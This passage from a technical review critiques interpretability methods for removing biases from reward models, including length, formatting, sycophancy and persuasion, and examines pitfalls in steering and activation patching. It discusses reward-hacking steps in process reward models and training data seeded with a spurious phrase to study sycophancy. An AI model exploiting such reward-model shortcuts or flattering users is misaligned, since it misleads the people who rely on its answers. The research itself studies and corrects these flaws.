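Step 5 of SteerRM removes ten features and also discards the reconstruction error e. Sun and colleagues measured the effect of discarding only e. When they replaced Skywork's hidden states with reconstructions and left every feature on, the reward changed by 0.65 to 1.14 on average, depending on the layer. For comparison, Nadaf found an average correctness gap of 4.5 on RewardBench for a later version of Skywork.

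To isolate the ten features, the comparison should be

effect of the features = r(reconstruction without the features) − r(reconstruction)

The before-and-after figures in the table instead compare the edited reconstruction with the untouched model.

How much this matters depends on whether reconstruction affects both answers equally. Suppose a correct answer has a reward of 2.0 and a wrong one 1.6. If reconstruction lowers both by 0.9, the correct answer still leads by 0.4. If it lowers the correct answer by 0.9 and the wrong one by 0.4, the wrong answer leads by 0.1, even with no feature switched off. The average size of the shift doesn't show whether both answers shifted equally.

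Reconstruction alone could produce the same pattern as the main result. If the autoencoders reproduced Markdown less faithfully than ordinary words, discarding the reconstruction error e would weaken the formatting signal, which would raise accuracy on Hard and lower it on Easy.

One of the robustness tests makes it less likely that autoencoder reconstruction explains the 9-point gain on Hard. When Sun and colleagues chose Skywork's ten features from only 100 pairs, six of them matched the original ten. The hidden states still went through an autoencoder, but Easy fell by just 0.9 points, Normal rose by 0.2 and Hard rose by 1.4, so reconstruction at those layers evidently doesn't produce a gain that large. This is only a partial control, however, because the two sets of features may have occupied different layers. The result also undercuts the claim that 100 pairs work about as well as 500.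 With features from just 50 pairs, Normal fell by 4.6 points, so a bad choice of features can clearly hurt performance.

The right baseline is therefore the reconstructed model with all its features on, and the missing run would be cheap. A researcher could also avoid the problem by subtracting the chosen features from the original hidden state:

h' = h − (sum of z·d over the chosen features)

This keeps e. Sun and colleagues prefer the full reconstruction because it keeps the edited state within the range of states the autoencoder can represent. But a state in that range can still be one that no ordinary text would produce.

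### Why the rival method collapsed

Sun and colleagues compared SteerRM with a simpler intervention without an autoencoder. For each target layer, they averaged the difference between the hidden states of the Markdown and plain versions to get a vector d, then subtracted d from the hidden states of every answer they scored. Average accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5% on the six models. They conclude that d mixes formatting with content quality, so subtracting it removes both, and that effective debiasing requires sparse features.

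There is a problem with this explanation. The method subtracts the same vector from both answers. If the reward were a linear function of the hidden state, the subtraction would cancel:

w·(h₁ − d) − w·(h₂ − d) = w·h₁ − w·h₂

No ranking could change, no matter how much information d contained about quality, so the whole collapse must come from later layers responding nonlinearly to the shifted states.

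The shifts may also have been far too large. A hidden state carries forward what earlier layers put there, so much of the Markdown difference in layer 3 is already present in layer 2. Subtracting the full difference at every layer therefore removes some of it repeatedly. If a one-unit difference carried through five layers unchanged, subtracting it at each layer would remove five units in total. A Markdown answer would end up four units beyond the plain version, and a plain answer five units beyond where it started, which are states that ordinary text is unlikely to produce.

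The results look more like this than like a simple loss of information about quality. Skywork's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 20.8% on Easy and rose from 47.3% to 81.5% on Hard, and URM's results were almost the same. Both models now usually gave the less formatted answer the higher score. QRM's accuracy was between 46% and 50% on all three splits, which is close to chance.

Formatting and quality may still overlap in the hidden states, but the experiment can't show this because SteerRM and the method it was compared with differ in more than sparsity. SteerRM removes only the features active in each answer, so a plain answer loses little, while the other method shifts every answer by the same amount. A fairer comparison would remove the component along d at a single layer. Fein and colleagues did this with a length direction at the final hidden state, and average accuracy fell by less than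 a point, so sparse features aren't always needed.

### Building the features into the reward

Reconstruction error disappears if the reward depends only on the features in the first place. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built such a model, called SARM. They trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama model, threw away all later layers, and put a new reward head directly on the features:

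r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + …

They then trained the remaining layers and the head on preference pairs, keeping the autoencoder's encoder frozen. There is no decoding step, and each feature's contribution to the reward is exactly its activity times its weight.

GPT-4o wrote the feature descriptions. Features for calculations and programming, and for ethical considerations, had positive weights, while features for offensive content and harmful advice had negative ones. The descriptions may be imprecise. One of the example texts for the "ethical considerations" feature is an ordinary closing line inviting the user to ask more questions, so the feature's positive weight could partly reward politeness.

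Zhang and colleagues tested whether they could control the reward by multiplying one feature's weight by a constant. They picked the feature that differed most between preferred and rejected answers on a safety benchmark. Rewards rose on the safety data and hardly changed on unrelated data. Under the reward formula, changing a weight always changes the reward wherever the feature is active, so the result shows only that the feature is mostly active on safety-related text. The rise also doesn't show that safe answers gained more than unsafe ones.

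The largest SARM model, with 4.2 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. A version with random numbers in place of the trained encoder still scored 68.4. So most of the benchmark performance doesn't depend on meaningful features, and a good score isn't evidence that the features match their labels.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test length or formatting. The results of such a test would apply to SARM but not to existing reward models, which may have learned different shortcuts. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders on ordinary reward models to look for features behind contradictory preferences, where a paraphrase or an inserted pattern changes the model's choice without changing the meaning.

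### Models that score each reasoning step

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. A search algorithm can use these scores to decide which partial solutions to continue, so one overrated step can lead to a wrong final answer. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a process reward model scored a step 0.973 even though the step required a number to be both at least 5 and at most −5.

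They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of two such models, using more than 190,000 steps from solutions to maths problems. They labelled a step as reward hacking if it was wrong but had a high score, and as normal otherwise. They then used a t-test to find the features whose average activity differed most between the two groups.

Instead of switching these features off, Song and colleagues average over their possible values:

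adjusted reward = sum over values v of P(v) × r(step, with the features set to v)

P(v) is how often the value v occurs in the data. Suppose a feature is at 0 in 70% of steps and at 2 in the other 30%, and a given step would score 0.5 with the feature at 0 and 0.9 with it at 2. The adjusted reward is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.62, whatever the feature's actual value on that step. The effect is similar to clamping at the median, since differences in the feature's value can no longer give two steps different rewards.

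The adjustment lowered the scores of reward-hacking steps by about 0.04 on average and barely changed those of normal steps. Repeating the procedure with randomly chosen features produced changes close to zero. This control used the same reconstruction, so reconstruction error probably explains little of the 0.04 drop. When the adjusted scores guided the search, average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K.

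These gains are useful, but they don't show that the process reward models depend on style or length. Song and colleagues assume that the chosen features have nothing to do with correctness, but their selection method doesn't test this. It compares wrong steps that scored high with all other steps, many of which scored low. Any feature that raises scores could stand out in that comparison, including one that responds to correct algebra.

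The labels may also be unreliable. One of the extra examples of reward hacking in the appendix is a correct solution. The accompanying text describes a missing minus sign and a wrong final answer of 256, but the printed steps include the minus sign and reach −256, which the text gives as the right answer. This may be only a mistake in the figure. But if the training labels contain the same kind of error, the method suppresses some features that the model needs to recognise correct reasoning.

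## Agreement with the user and persuasive tone

On factual questions, agreement with the user is hard to separate from correctness. Persuasiveness is similarly hard to separate from quality, since good reasons make an answer both more convincing and better. Interventions on these two cues have given less clear results than those on length or Markdown, which may be partly due to how researchers built the directions.

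### How often reward models side with the user

Fein and colleagues tested agreement with the user on the same five reward models and four question sets they had used for hedging. The table shows how often the option suggested by the user got the highest reward, counting only questions that each reward model got right without a suggestion.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion (%) | Agrees with a right suggestion (%) |
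|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7 | 95.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3 | 99.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8 | 89.3 |

A reward model that ignored suggestions would score 0% in the first column (regressive sycophancy) and 100% in the second (progressive sycophancy). DeBERTa favored the user's answer about 60% of the time, whether the user was right or wrong. AllenAI-Llama-8B almost always kept a right answer that the user endorsed, but it switched from a right answer to the user's wrong one in 58% of cases.

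Some of the agreement with wrong suggestions may be instability. When DeBERTa had ranked the correct option first and the user then endorsed that option, DeBERTa still switched to another one 40% of the time, which agreement can't explain. Adding any line to the prompt changes the hidden states, which could reverse a close ranking, and some of the original correct rankings were probably close. Skywork-Qwen-8B and AllenAI-Llama-8B switched only 4.1% and 0.4% of the time, so instability probably explains little of their agreement with wrong suggestions. A neutral control line, such as "I have been thinking about this", would measure the instability directly.

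### Removing an agreement direction

Fein and colleagues used prompts in which the user says "I think the answer is" followed by an option. They built the direction by contrasting answers that repeated the user's option with answers that gave a different one, then projected that direction out as they had for length.

The table gives simple averages over the four question sets. The right-hand column shows how often a right suggestion led to the right answer on questions that the reward model got wrong without help. The earlier table covers a different group of questions.

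| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion: before → after (%) | Right suggestion corrects a mistake: before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3 → 64.4 | 43.5 → 29.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6 → 34.8 | 47.3 → 25.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8 → 18.3 | 43.6 → 25.7 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9 → 50.1 | 81.8 → 28.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3 → 24.5 | 39.2 → 26.5 |

After the edit, average agreement with wrong suggestions fell by 2 to 11 points, while the average help from right suggestions fell by 13 to 54. Some individual results were odd. On school maths, for example, the edit raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions from 75.6% to 88.7% and cut the help from right ones from 96.3% to 27.6%. Fein and colleagues conclude that the edit cannot reduce faulty agreement without reducing helpful agreement or causing some other harm. They classify sycophancy as a complex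 bias, in which agreement lies along the same direction as useful signals.

The loss of help is weak evidence for this conclusion, because a perfectly successful edit would also remove the help in the right-hand column. If a reward model scores a wrong option higher when there is no suggestion, and an edit removes all effect of suggestions, the model will still score the wrong option higher and its help rate will be zero. Something like this may have happened to Skywork-Qwen-8B on BigBench, the set of mixed reasoning tasks. Its agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, and its help rate from right ones fell from 57.0% to 16.8%.

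A better check for damage would use questions that the reward model already gets right, and test whether it still scores the right answer higher after the edit when the user endorses that answer. The detailed results for the edit give the help rate only on questions the model got wrong.

The more serious failure is that wrong agreement fell only slightly. This doesn't show that sycophancy is nonlinear, because a badly chosen direction can produce the same pattern in a completely linear model.

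### A linear model in which the edit fails

In a toy reward model, the hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if not, and the second is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not. The reward head is w = (1.2, 0.8). When the user suggests the right answer, it scores 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 higher than a wrong one. When the user suggests a wrong answer, the right one scores 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 lower, so the toy model is sycophantic.

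Suppose a researcher builds the agreement direction only from prompts where the user's suggestion is right. Every agreeing answer is then right and every disagreeing answer is wrong, so the difference of averages is (1, 1), an equal mixture of agreement and correctness. Removing it changes the head to (0.2, −0.2). If half of the suggestions are wrong instead, and the disagreeing answer is right whenever the suggestion is wrong, correctness cancels out. The direction is then (1, 0), and removing it changes the head to (0, 0.8).

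| Edit | Right answer's lead, user suggests the right answer | Right answer's lead, user suggests the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Direction from right suggestions only | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Direction from an equal mix | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Editing with the mixed direction eliminates the support for right suggestions but leaves agreement with wrong ones unchanged, which is close to the result for AllenAI-Llama-8B. If the hidden state separated right from wrong more widely than agreement from disagreement, the same edit would increase agreement with wrong suggestions, as it did on school maths. Editing with the balanced direction removes the sycophancy completely.

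The published template doesn't specify how many of the suggestions used to build the direction were right, so this explanation is a guess. A researcher could easily check it. For a question whose answer is 15, they can score "15" and "12" with a user who suggests 15, then with a user who suggests 12. Two of these four combinations agree with the user and two disagree. Each pair includes one correct answer, so the direction contains no average difference in correctness.

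Even a balanced direction might fail, for a reason unrelated to nonlinearity. As with position bias, the suggestion may act in earlier layers, which could then represent the suggested answer as correct. In that case, no edit to the reward head could remove the suggestion's effect without weakening the response to correctness. Fein and colleagues seem to have this explanation in mind. The patching experiment proposed earlier, with two different suggestions, would test this explanation.

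### What iterative null-space projection adds

In an appendix, Fein and colleagues look for independent evidence with iterative null-space projection. This method trains a linear classifier to separate two groups of hidden states, projects out the direction the classifier uses, and trains a second classifier on what remains. If a single direction carried the distinction, the second classifier should perform close to chance. They measure performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

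For hedging, the first classifier's AUC ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 across the five reward models, while the second's ranged from only 0.52 to 0.56. For sycophancy, the ranges were 0.49 to 0.77 for the first and 0.38 to 0.53 for the second. Fein and colleagues interpret the first classifier's low AUCs for sycophancy and the second's uneven ones as signs that the model represents sycophancy along several redundant pathways.

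The sycophancy test compares answers that agree with a user's wrong suggestion to answers that agree with a right one. Because both groups agree with the user, a low AUC shows that the linear classifier had trouble telling right agreement from wrong agreement. It does not show that agreement itself is hard to detect with such a classifier. According to the caption to the results, the near-chance values indicate a shared direction for both kinds of agreement, which fits a simple linear representation at least as well as a complex one.

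The low AUC also doesn't mean the reward model can't distinguish the two. AllenAI-Llama-8B has a first AUC of only 0.606, yet it agreed with 99.6% of right suggestions and 58.3% of wrong ones. This mismatch probably arises because the classifier pools states from many questions, while the reward model ranks options within one question. Differences between a history question and an algebra problem could easily outweigh the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

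To be useful, this test would need to train the classifier on agreeing and disagreeing answers, with correctness balanced across the two groups. If the first AUC were near 1 and the second near 0.5, agreement would look much like hedging.

### Separating the two during training

Another option is to train the reward model so that its reward head receives no information about agreement with the user. Yang and colleagues' reward model, CausalRM, splits its hidden state into two parts during training, and the reward head uses only one of them. A second head predicts people's preferences from the other part, and training penalises the network when those predictions are accurate.

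The sycophancy test of CausalRM uses a stock phrase. The researchers put "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, they added it to 30% of each, so the phrase doesn't indicate which answer was preferred. On the HH-RLHF test questions, an ordinary reward model scored 59.2% when trained on the altered data and 70.6% when trained on the original data. CausalRM scored 70.6% with the altered data and 72.3% with the original.

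The drop for the ordinary reward model is about as large as it could be. If the phrase was added to each test answer independently, exactly one answer has it in 42% of pairs. A reward model that always chose that answer would get half of those pairs right. With normal accuracy on the other 58%, its overall accuracy would be about 62%, and the ordinary model did slightly worse than that.

CausalRM clearly depends on the phrase far less, but its training objective doesn't explain why. In the altered data, the phrase strongly predicts the preferred answer, so the preference loss encourages the part that feeds the reward to keep it. The second head adds to this pressure by penalising the other part for holding the phrase. A separate penalty limits how much information the first part can carry, but a single yes-or-no cue contains very little information.

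The phrase is also a poor proxy for agreement because it signals willingness to help and doesn't vary with the user's beliefs. A reward model's scores could stop depending on the phrase and still be higher for answers that endorse a user's mistake.

### Steering toward a concept

Steering adds a multiple α of a direction v to the hidden state instead of removing the direction. Plotting the reward against α gives a dose-response curve, whose slope is the change in reward per unit of v added.

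Nadaf included such a test in reward-lens. For each of six concepts, the library takes pairs of texts, one with more of the concept than the other, averages the difference between their hidden states at the last token, and scales the result to a vector of size 1. It then adds between −2 and 2 times this vector and records the reward. The table gives the slope of reward against the amount added for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. It also gives the cosine between each vector and the reward head's weights, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

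| Direction | Cosine with w | Slope | Slope ÷ cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | +1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | +0.911 | 2.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | +0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | 0.287 | +0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | +0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | +0.711 | 2.90 |

The last column is nearly constant, and there is a simple reason for that. The library's default is to add the direction at the final layer, and Nadaf gives no other layer for this experiment. Apart from a normalisation step, only the reward head comes after that point, so

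change in reward ≈ α(w·v) = α × (size of w) × (cosine of v and w)

The slope is then the cosine multiplied by a constant, so it gives almost no information beyond a dot product that anyone could compute without running the model.

Nadaf takes the straight curves as strong evidence that the model represents each concept as a linear direction, but at the final layer almost any vector, even a random one, would give a nearly straight line. He also says the reward signal contains a "near-pure linear copy" of the agreement direction, but a cosine of 0.340 corresponds to an angle of about 70 degrees, so most of w points in other directions.

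In ArmoRM, the other reward model he tested, the ratio varies from 0.05 to 0.10 instead of staying constant, and the slopes are at most around a hundredth the size of the first model's. Its cosines again use an average of its objectives instead of the actual reward, so for this model the slope does contain information that the cosine misses.

Steering at the final layer will also rarely change which of two answers scores higher, because adding the same vector to both shifts their scores by nearly the same amount, as in the method that Sun and colleagues compared with SteerRM.

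### Why opposite concepts both raise the reward

The confidence and hedging directions both raise Skywork's reward, even though confidence and hedging are opposites. As with the length direction, the slope multiplied by the size of the unscaled difference is roughly the average difference in reward between the two sets of texts. The positive slopes therefore mean that Nadaf's confident examples and hedged examples each got higher rewards, on average, than their own comparison texts.

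Those pairs probably differed in more than tone. If the examples of every concept also tended to be better or fuller answers, all six directions would share a component that raises the reward. If the confidence and hedging directions consist of a shared part and exactly opposite parts, the shared part contributes about 0.74 to each slope, and the contrast between confidence and hedging contributes only 0.03. A quick check would be to subtract the average of the six directions from each one and measure the slopes again.

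In Nadaf's steering test, adding the agreement direction raised the reward. Nadaf also scored pairs of texts in which one answer honestly corrects a false claim and the other flatters the user and accepts the claim. Skywork gave the flattering answers lower rewards, with an effect size of −5.82. The reasoning above helps explain this apparent contradiction.

Nadaf explains the two results by proposing that the model rewards substantive agreement and penalises flattery. That may be right, and the results are certainly compatible. Steering changes only one direction, whereas the flattering answers are also factually wrong. If agreement added 0.5 to the reward and the factual error subtracted 2.0, the flattering answer would score 1.5 lower even though the model rewarded agreement.

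But verbosity and confidence show the same mismatch as agreement. In the text probes, Skywork also gave lower rewards to longer answers and to more confident ones, although the directions for both concepts have positive slopes. An explanation specific to flattery can't account for these two mismatches, while a component shared by all six directions could account for all three.

The text probes are also tiny, with three pairs for length and two each for confidence and sycophancy. The effect size is the average change in reward divided by its standard deviation, so with two pairs it mostly measures how similar the two changes were. Drops of 0.88 and 1.12 would give about −5.9, and so would drops of 0.0088 and 0.0112. We can therefore tell from the reported −5.82 that both flattering answers lost reward, but not how much.

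### Persuasiveness as a bundle of cues

An answer can persuade through a confident tone, an appeal to authority, fluent prose, or rhetoric such as raising an objection to dismiss it. Some of these can also be signs of quality. A direction that separated persuasive answers from dull ones would probably include all of them, along with the strength of the reasons given, so it makes more sense to test them separately.

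Confidence is the part of persuasive tone with the most direct evidence. Removing a hedging direction, as described earlier, sharply reduced the penalty for a stock expression of doubt. Politeness is another part. In the SteerRM experiment, adding polite phrases to wrong answers lowered accuracy, which recovered after the researchers switched off ten features.

The nearest evidence on authority comes from the BiasReducer experiments by Liu and colleagues. One of their benchmarks, JudgeBiasBench, covers seven qualities, including authority and assertiveness. The combined edit to the reward head raised average accuracy in all five reward models, by between 1.7 points (Qwen3-1.7B) and 13.4 points (Mistral-7B). The edit didn't always beat retraining. On GRM-8B, the fine-tuned model reached 78.4%, compared with 74.7% for the edited one.

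These averages combine all seven qualities, so they don't show how much of the gain came from authority or assertiveness. The method also has no edit for authority, so any improvement on the authority pairs must come through another edit, such as the one for confidence or hedging. The hedging edit has less support than most of the others because Liu and colleagues trained its coordinate only on natural differences between answers, without rewrites that deliberately add or remove doubt.

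Fluency is harder to isolate. Fein and colleagues tested a related question, whether rewards rise when an answer is more typical of one language model's writing than of others'. They scored 4,800 answers and compared the rewards with each answer's probability under ten language models. All five reward models gave higher rewards to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with rank correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. To measure how typical a text was of one model, they subtracted its probability under the others, which removes much of what people would call fluency and leaves that model's particular style. The correlations also pool rewards across prompts, which makes them harder to interpret.

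Fein and colleagues argue that a simple linear edit cannot remove this preference for a familiar style, but their own null-space test is less discouraging. After they removed one direction, a linear classifier's AUC for style fell from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62, about as low as for length after the same step. The classifier could no longer detect the style easily, but the reward may still depend on it.

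Stock hedges and polite phrases are short additions to an answer, very different from a careful, well-organised argument for a false conclusion. To test that case, a researcher could write four arguments for each question, with a plain and a persuasive version for both the right answer and a wrong one. All four should have the same length and number of reasons. People who don't know the answer could rate how convincing they find each argument, to check that the persuasive versions are more convincing. Researchers could then measure the cue gap and the correctness gap before and after an edit.

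### Language models as judges

Developers also use language models as judges. A judge usually gets both answers in one prompt and replies with "A" or "B". It has no reward head, but much of the algebra carries over. If u_A and u_B are the vectors that the output layer uses to score the two replies, and h is the final hidden state, then

preference for A over B = (u_A − u_B)·h

The vector u_A − u_B replaces w, and a researcher can remove a direction from h or steer along it as before.

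However, the direction has to be constructed differently for a judge that compares two answers. A reward model's hidden state describes one answer, so it can have a direction for "this answer is confident". A judge's final state describes a comparison, so the direction should represent whether A is more confident than B. To find it, the researcher has to contrast prompts where A is the confident answer with prompts where B is. If the researcher instead contrasts pairs that contain a confident answer with pairs that don't, and puts the confident answer first half of the time, the effect on the verdict will tend to cancel. Running every pair in both orders would also keep a preference for the first answer from being mistaken for a preference for confidence.

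Persuasion is harder to test for in judges that write out their reasoning before the verdict. A persuasive answer may already have shaped that reasoning, and an edit at the last token leaves the text in place, so a null result would be weak evidence that persuasion had no effect. Editing the hidden states while the judge writes could catch the effect, but it also changes the text and everything that follows. Researchers can separate the edit's direct effect on the verdict from its effect through the reasoning by running the intervention twice, once with the original reasoning held fixed and once with the judge free to write it again.

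## Checks on whether an intervention did what it was meant to do

Suppose a researcher removes a length direction and the cue gap falls from 1.0 to 0.3. The reward model may have been using that direction to reward length. But the edit may also have created a hidden state that the later layers handle erratically, or removed something else that differed between the answers. If the gap stays at 1.0, the reward may not depend on length, or another part of the network may have supplied the missing signal. The researcher can't tell these explanations apart from the gaps alone, but can often do so with a few extra runs.

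### States that no ordinary text produces

A reward model's later layers learned to process the hidden states that text produces, and an intervention can easily create a state unlike those. Suppose the ordinary values of two numbers in the hidden state fill a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both ordinary, but combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre.

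In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved that the only convex shape that avoids this problem is a box aligned with the coordinates. They also tested three kinds of intervention on language models: adding a difference of averages, replacing a state with its sparse-autoencoder reconstruction, and swapping a learned subspace. All three moved the states measurably away from the ordinary distribution.

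Grant and colleagues call a divergence from the model's usual states harmless if it lies in directions that the rest of the computation ignores. Any change to a reward model's final hidden state at right angles to w is harmless in this sense. A pernicious divergence changes the output by activating a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs.

Their worked example carries over to a reward model if we treat the output as the reward. The hidden state has four numbers, and the reward is the sum of three units:

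u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The confident answers have states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), with rewards of 0.25 and 0.5. The hesitant answers have states (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and both get 0. Subtracting the hesitant average from the confident average gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this to the hesitant states raises their rewards to 0.5 and 0.25. Although steering seems to have worked on both, the first answer's entire reward comes from u₃, which is inactive for all four original states. The second answer's reward comes from u₁, which is also active for one of the confident answers.

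Recording which units are active before and after the edit would show the difference. Grant and colleagues also suggest projecting the edited state back onto the region spanned by ordinary confident states. They say the effect then disappears, and that this confirms divergence caused it. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because both edited states project to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the reward is 0, so the effect also disappears for the answer that used an ordinary unit. That point is the average of the two confident states, so a state can lie between ordinary ones and still get an unusual reward.

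Varying the size of the intervention works better here. If the researcher adds a fraction t of the difference, the second answer's reward rises steadily, as 0.25t, while the first answer's reward stays at 0 until t reaches two thirds and then climbs quickly. A flat stretch followed by a sudden rise is a good reason to look for a silent pathway, though ordinary networks have thresholds too.

### Measuring how unusual a state is

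Nadaf's reward-lens library includes an automatic check for off-distribution states. It collects a component's activations on ordinary answers, computes their average μ and covariance Σ, and measures how far a patched activation a lies from them:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a state is from the average, taking account of how its numbers vary together. Suppose two numbers each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The state (1, 1) has a distance of about 1.0, while (1, −1) has a distance of about 4.5. Both are the same straight-line distance from the average, but the second is more unusual because the two numbers tend to rise and fall together.

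The library flags any activation with D above 2. It calls a flagged patch harmless if the patch changes the reward by less than 10% of the original reward difference between the two answers, and pernicious otherwise. The reliability score is the share of components without a pernicious flag, and the library warns the user if this score is below 0.7.

A cut-off of 2 may suit a state with one or two numbers, but it is far too low for 4,096. If ordinary activations followed the fitted normal distribution, D² would average 4,096, so a typical ordinary activation would have a distance of about 64. The check would flag almost everything. (With one activation per text, it would also need more than 4,096 texts, because otherwise Σ has no inverse without some further adjustment.)

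Once the check flags almost everything, the reliability score mostly measures how many effects are small. If 20 of 64 blocks each move the reward by more than 10%, the score is 0.69 and the library warns the user, even if all 20 effects are genuine. The size of an effect also doesn't show whether it used a silent pathway, which is what Grant and colleagues call pernicious. Nadaf describes the check but reports no results from it.

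A researcher can set the cut-off by computing D for ordinary activations left out of the fit and flagging only patches whose D is higher than that of, say, 99% of them. For each flagged patch, the researcher then needs to look more closely at the later layers.

### Dormant and cancelling pathways

A patch can change the reward exactly as expected through a route that normally carries no signal. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network of three hidden units. The first copies the input x but has no connection to the output. The second connects to the output with weight 2 but is always 0. The third copies x and connects to the output with weight 1, so it alone determines the output.

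For x = 1 the hidden state is (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. For x = 3 the state is (3, 0, 3) and the output is 3. Suppose we patch from the second run into the first, but only along an equal mixture of the first two units. The states differ by (2, 0, 2), and the part of this difference along the mixture is (1, 1, 0). The patched state is (2, 1, 1), and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. Neither unit in the mixture carries x to the output, but a researcher might conclude from this result that the mixture does. The difference between the runs comes from the disconnected unit and reaches the output through the dormant unit.

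Makelov and colleagues propose two tests. The first removes the part of the direction that is disconnected from the output and patches again. In the example, this leaves only the dormant unit, which is 0 in both runs, so the patch has no effect. The second compares how much ordinary examples vary along the connected and disconnected parts. If they barely vary along the connected part, the original effect was probably an illusion.

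*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) summarises a 2024 reply in which Wu and colleagues argue that such effects can still be meaningful. Someone who wants to control the reward may not care which route an edit takes, as long as it works reliably. But the route matters when explaining why the model gave a verbose answer a high reward, because a dormant pathway contributed nothing to that reward.

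Ordinary activation patching can go wrong in a similar way when two components cancel. In an example from Grant and colleagues, the output is

r = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and h₁ always equals h₂ on ordinary inputs. If two answers have the states (1, 1, 1, 1) and (3, 3, −1, −1), their rewards are 1 and −1. Copying only h₂ from the second answer into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and a reward of −1. The normalised effect is exactly 1, although h₁ and h₂ together never affect an ordinary reward. Patching both at once changes nothing. Grant and colleagues consider exact cancellation unlikely in real networks, but partial cancellation would also inflate the effect of patching one component.

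Tanyel and Ayvaz propose comparing any patch along a learned direction with a patch of the whole hidden state at the same place. If the reward head is linear and we split the final hidden state into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of patching the parts add up to the effect of patching the whole. One part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts have the opposite effect. For example, let the reward head's weights be w = (2, 0), and let two answers' states differ by (0, 3). The answers have equal rewards, so patching the whole state doesn't change the reward. But patching along (1, 1)/√2 raises it by 3, and patching along (1, −1)/√2 lowers it by 3. A search for the largest effect would find the first direction and make the reward seem to depend strongly on it, even though the two answers have the same reward.

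In language models, patching a learned direction commonly changes the output more than patching the entire state at the same place. In one movie-review example with Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz patched a learned direction at one word in layer 10, which moved the model's answer 86% as far as replacing the whole input did. Patching the entire state there moved it only about 10% as far, even in the most favourable context. When they froze the attention patterns in later layers, 89% of the learned direction's effect disappeared. Changing the training objective so that it no longer rewarded larger effects removed most of the excess in their experiments.

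A direction isn't necessarily illusory just because patching it has a larger effect than patching the whole activation. In Makelov and colleagues' experiments on completing a sentence with the right name, patching one direction in the hidden state reduced the model's preference for the original name by 140.7%, while patching the whole state reduced it by 123.6%. They judged that direction faithful to the model's computation. Patching a direction inside an MLP that they judged illusory reduced the preference by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP slightly increased it.

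This kind of inflation is a minor concern for the length and hedging edits of Fein and colleagues and for Nadaf's steering directions, because all of these are differences of averages and none were trained to produce a large effect. With a linear head, patching along the average difference has the same average effect as patching the whole final state on the pairs that supplied the direction. Comparing the two would become essential if researchers trained a direction to move the reward as far as possible.

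### Components that compensate for each other

Language model researchers use the term self-repair for cases where later components make up for an ablated one. Suppose block A adds 1.0 to the reward for a confident tone. Block B, in a later layer, adds 0.8 for the same tone, but only when A's signal is missing. Ablating A lowers the reward by only 0.2, and ablating B alone changes nothing because B was inactive. A researcher who tested the blocks one at a time would therefore miss most of the 1.0 bonus.

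Two further runs would reveal the dependence. The first ablates A while holding B's output at its original value, which measures A's contribution without compensation. The second ablates both, which tests whether the pair is necessary. Each run lowers the reward by 1.0. With dozens of blocks, researchers can't try every combination, so they need a way to choose candidates. One option is to look for later blocks whose outputs change most when they ablate A.

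The normalisation step before the reward head can also partly compensate for an ablation. It divides the hidden state by a measure of its size, so removing a large component scales up the remaining ones. Suppose the hidden state is (3, 4), the measure is ordinary vector length, and the reward head's weights are w = (1, 1). The reward is then 7/5 = 1.4. Setting the second number to 0 changes the reward to 3/3 = 1.0, a fall of 0.4. If the divisor were held at 5, the reward would be 3/5 = 0.6, a fall of 0.8. The ordinary ablation therefore misses half of the second number's contribution.

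Neither mechanism can affect an edit to the state that goes directly into a linear head, because no layers come between them. Fein and colleagues edit that state in their four newer models, so compensation by later layers can't explain why some of those models' agreement with wrong suggestions remained after the sycophancy edit. Later layers could still have compensated for the neurons that Shinoda and colleagues clamped inside FsfairX.

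### Cues that survive the edit

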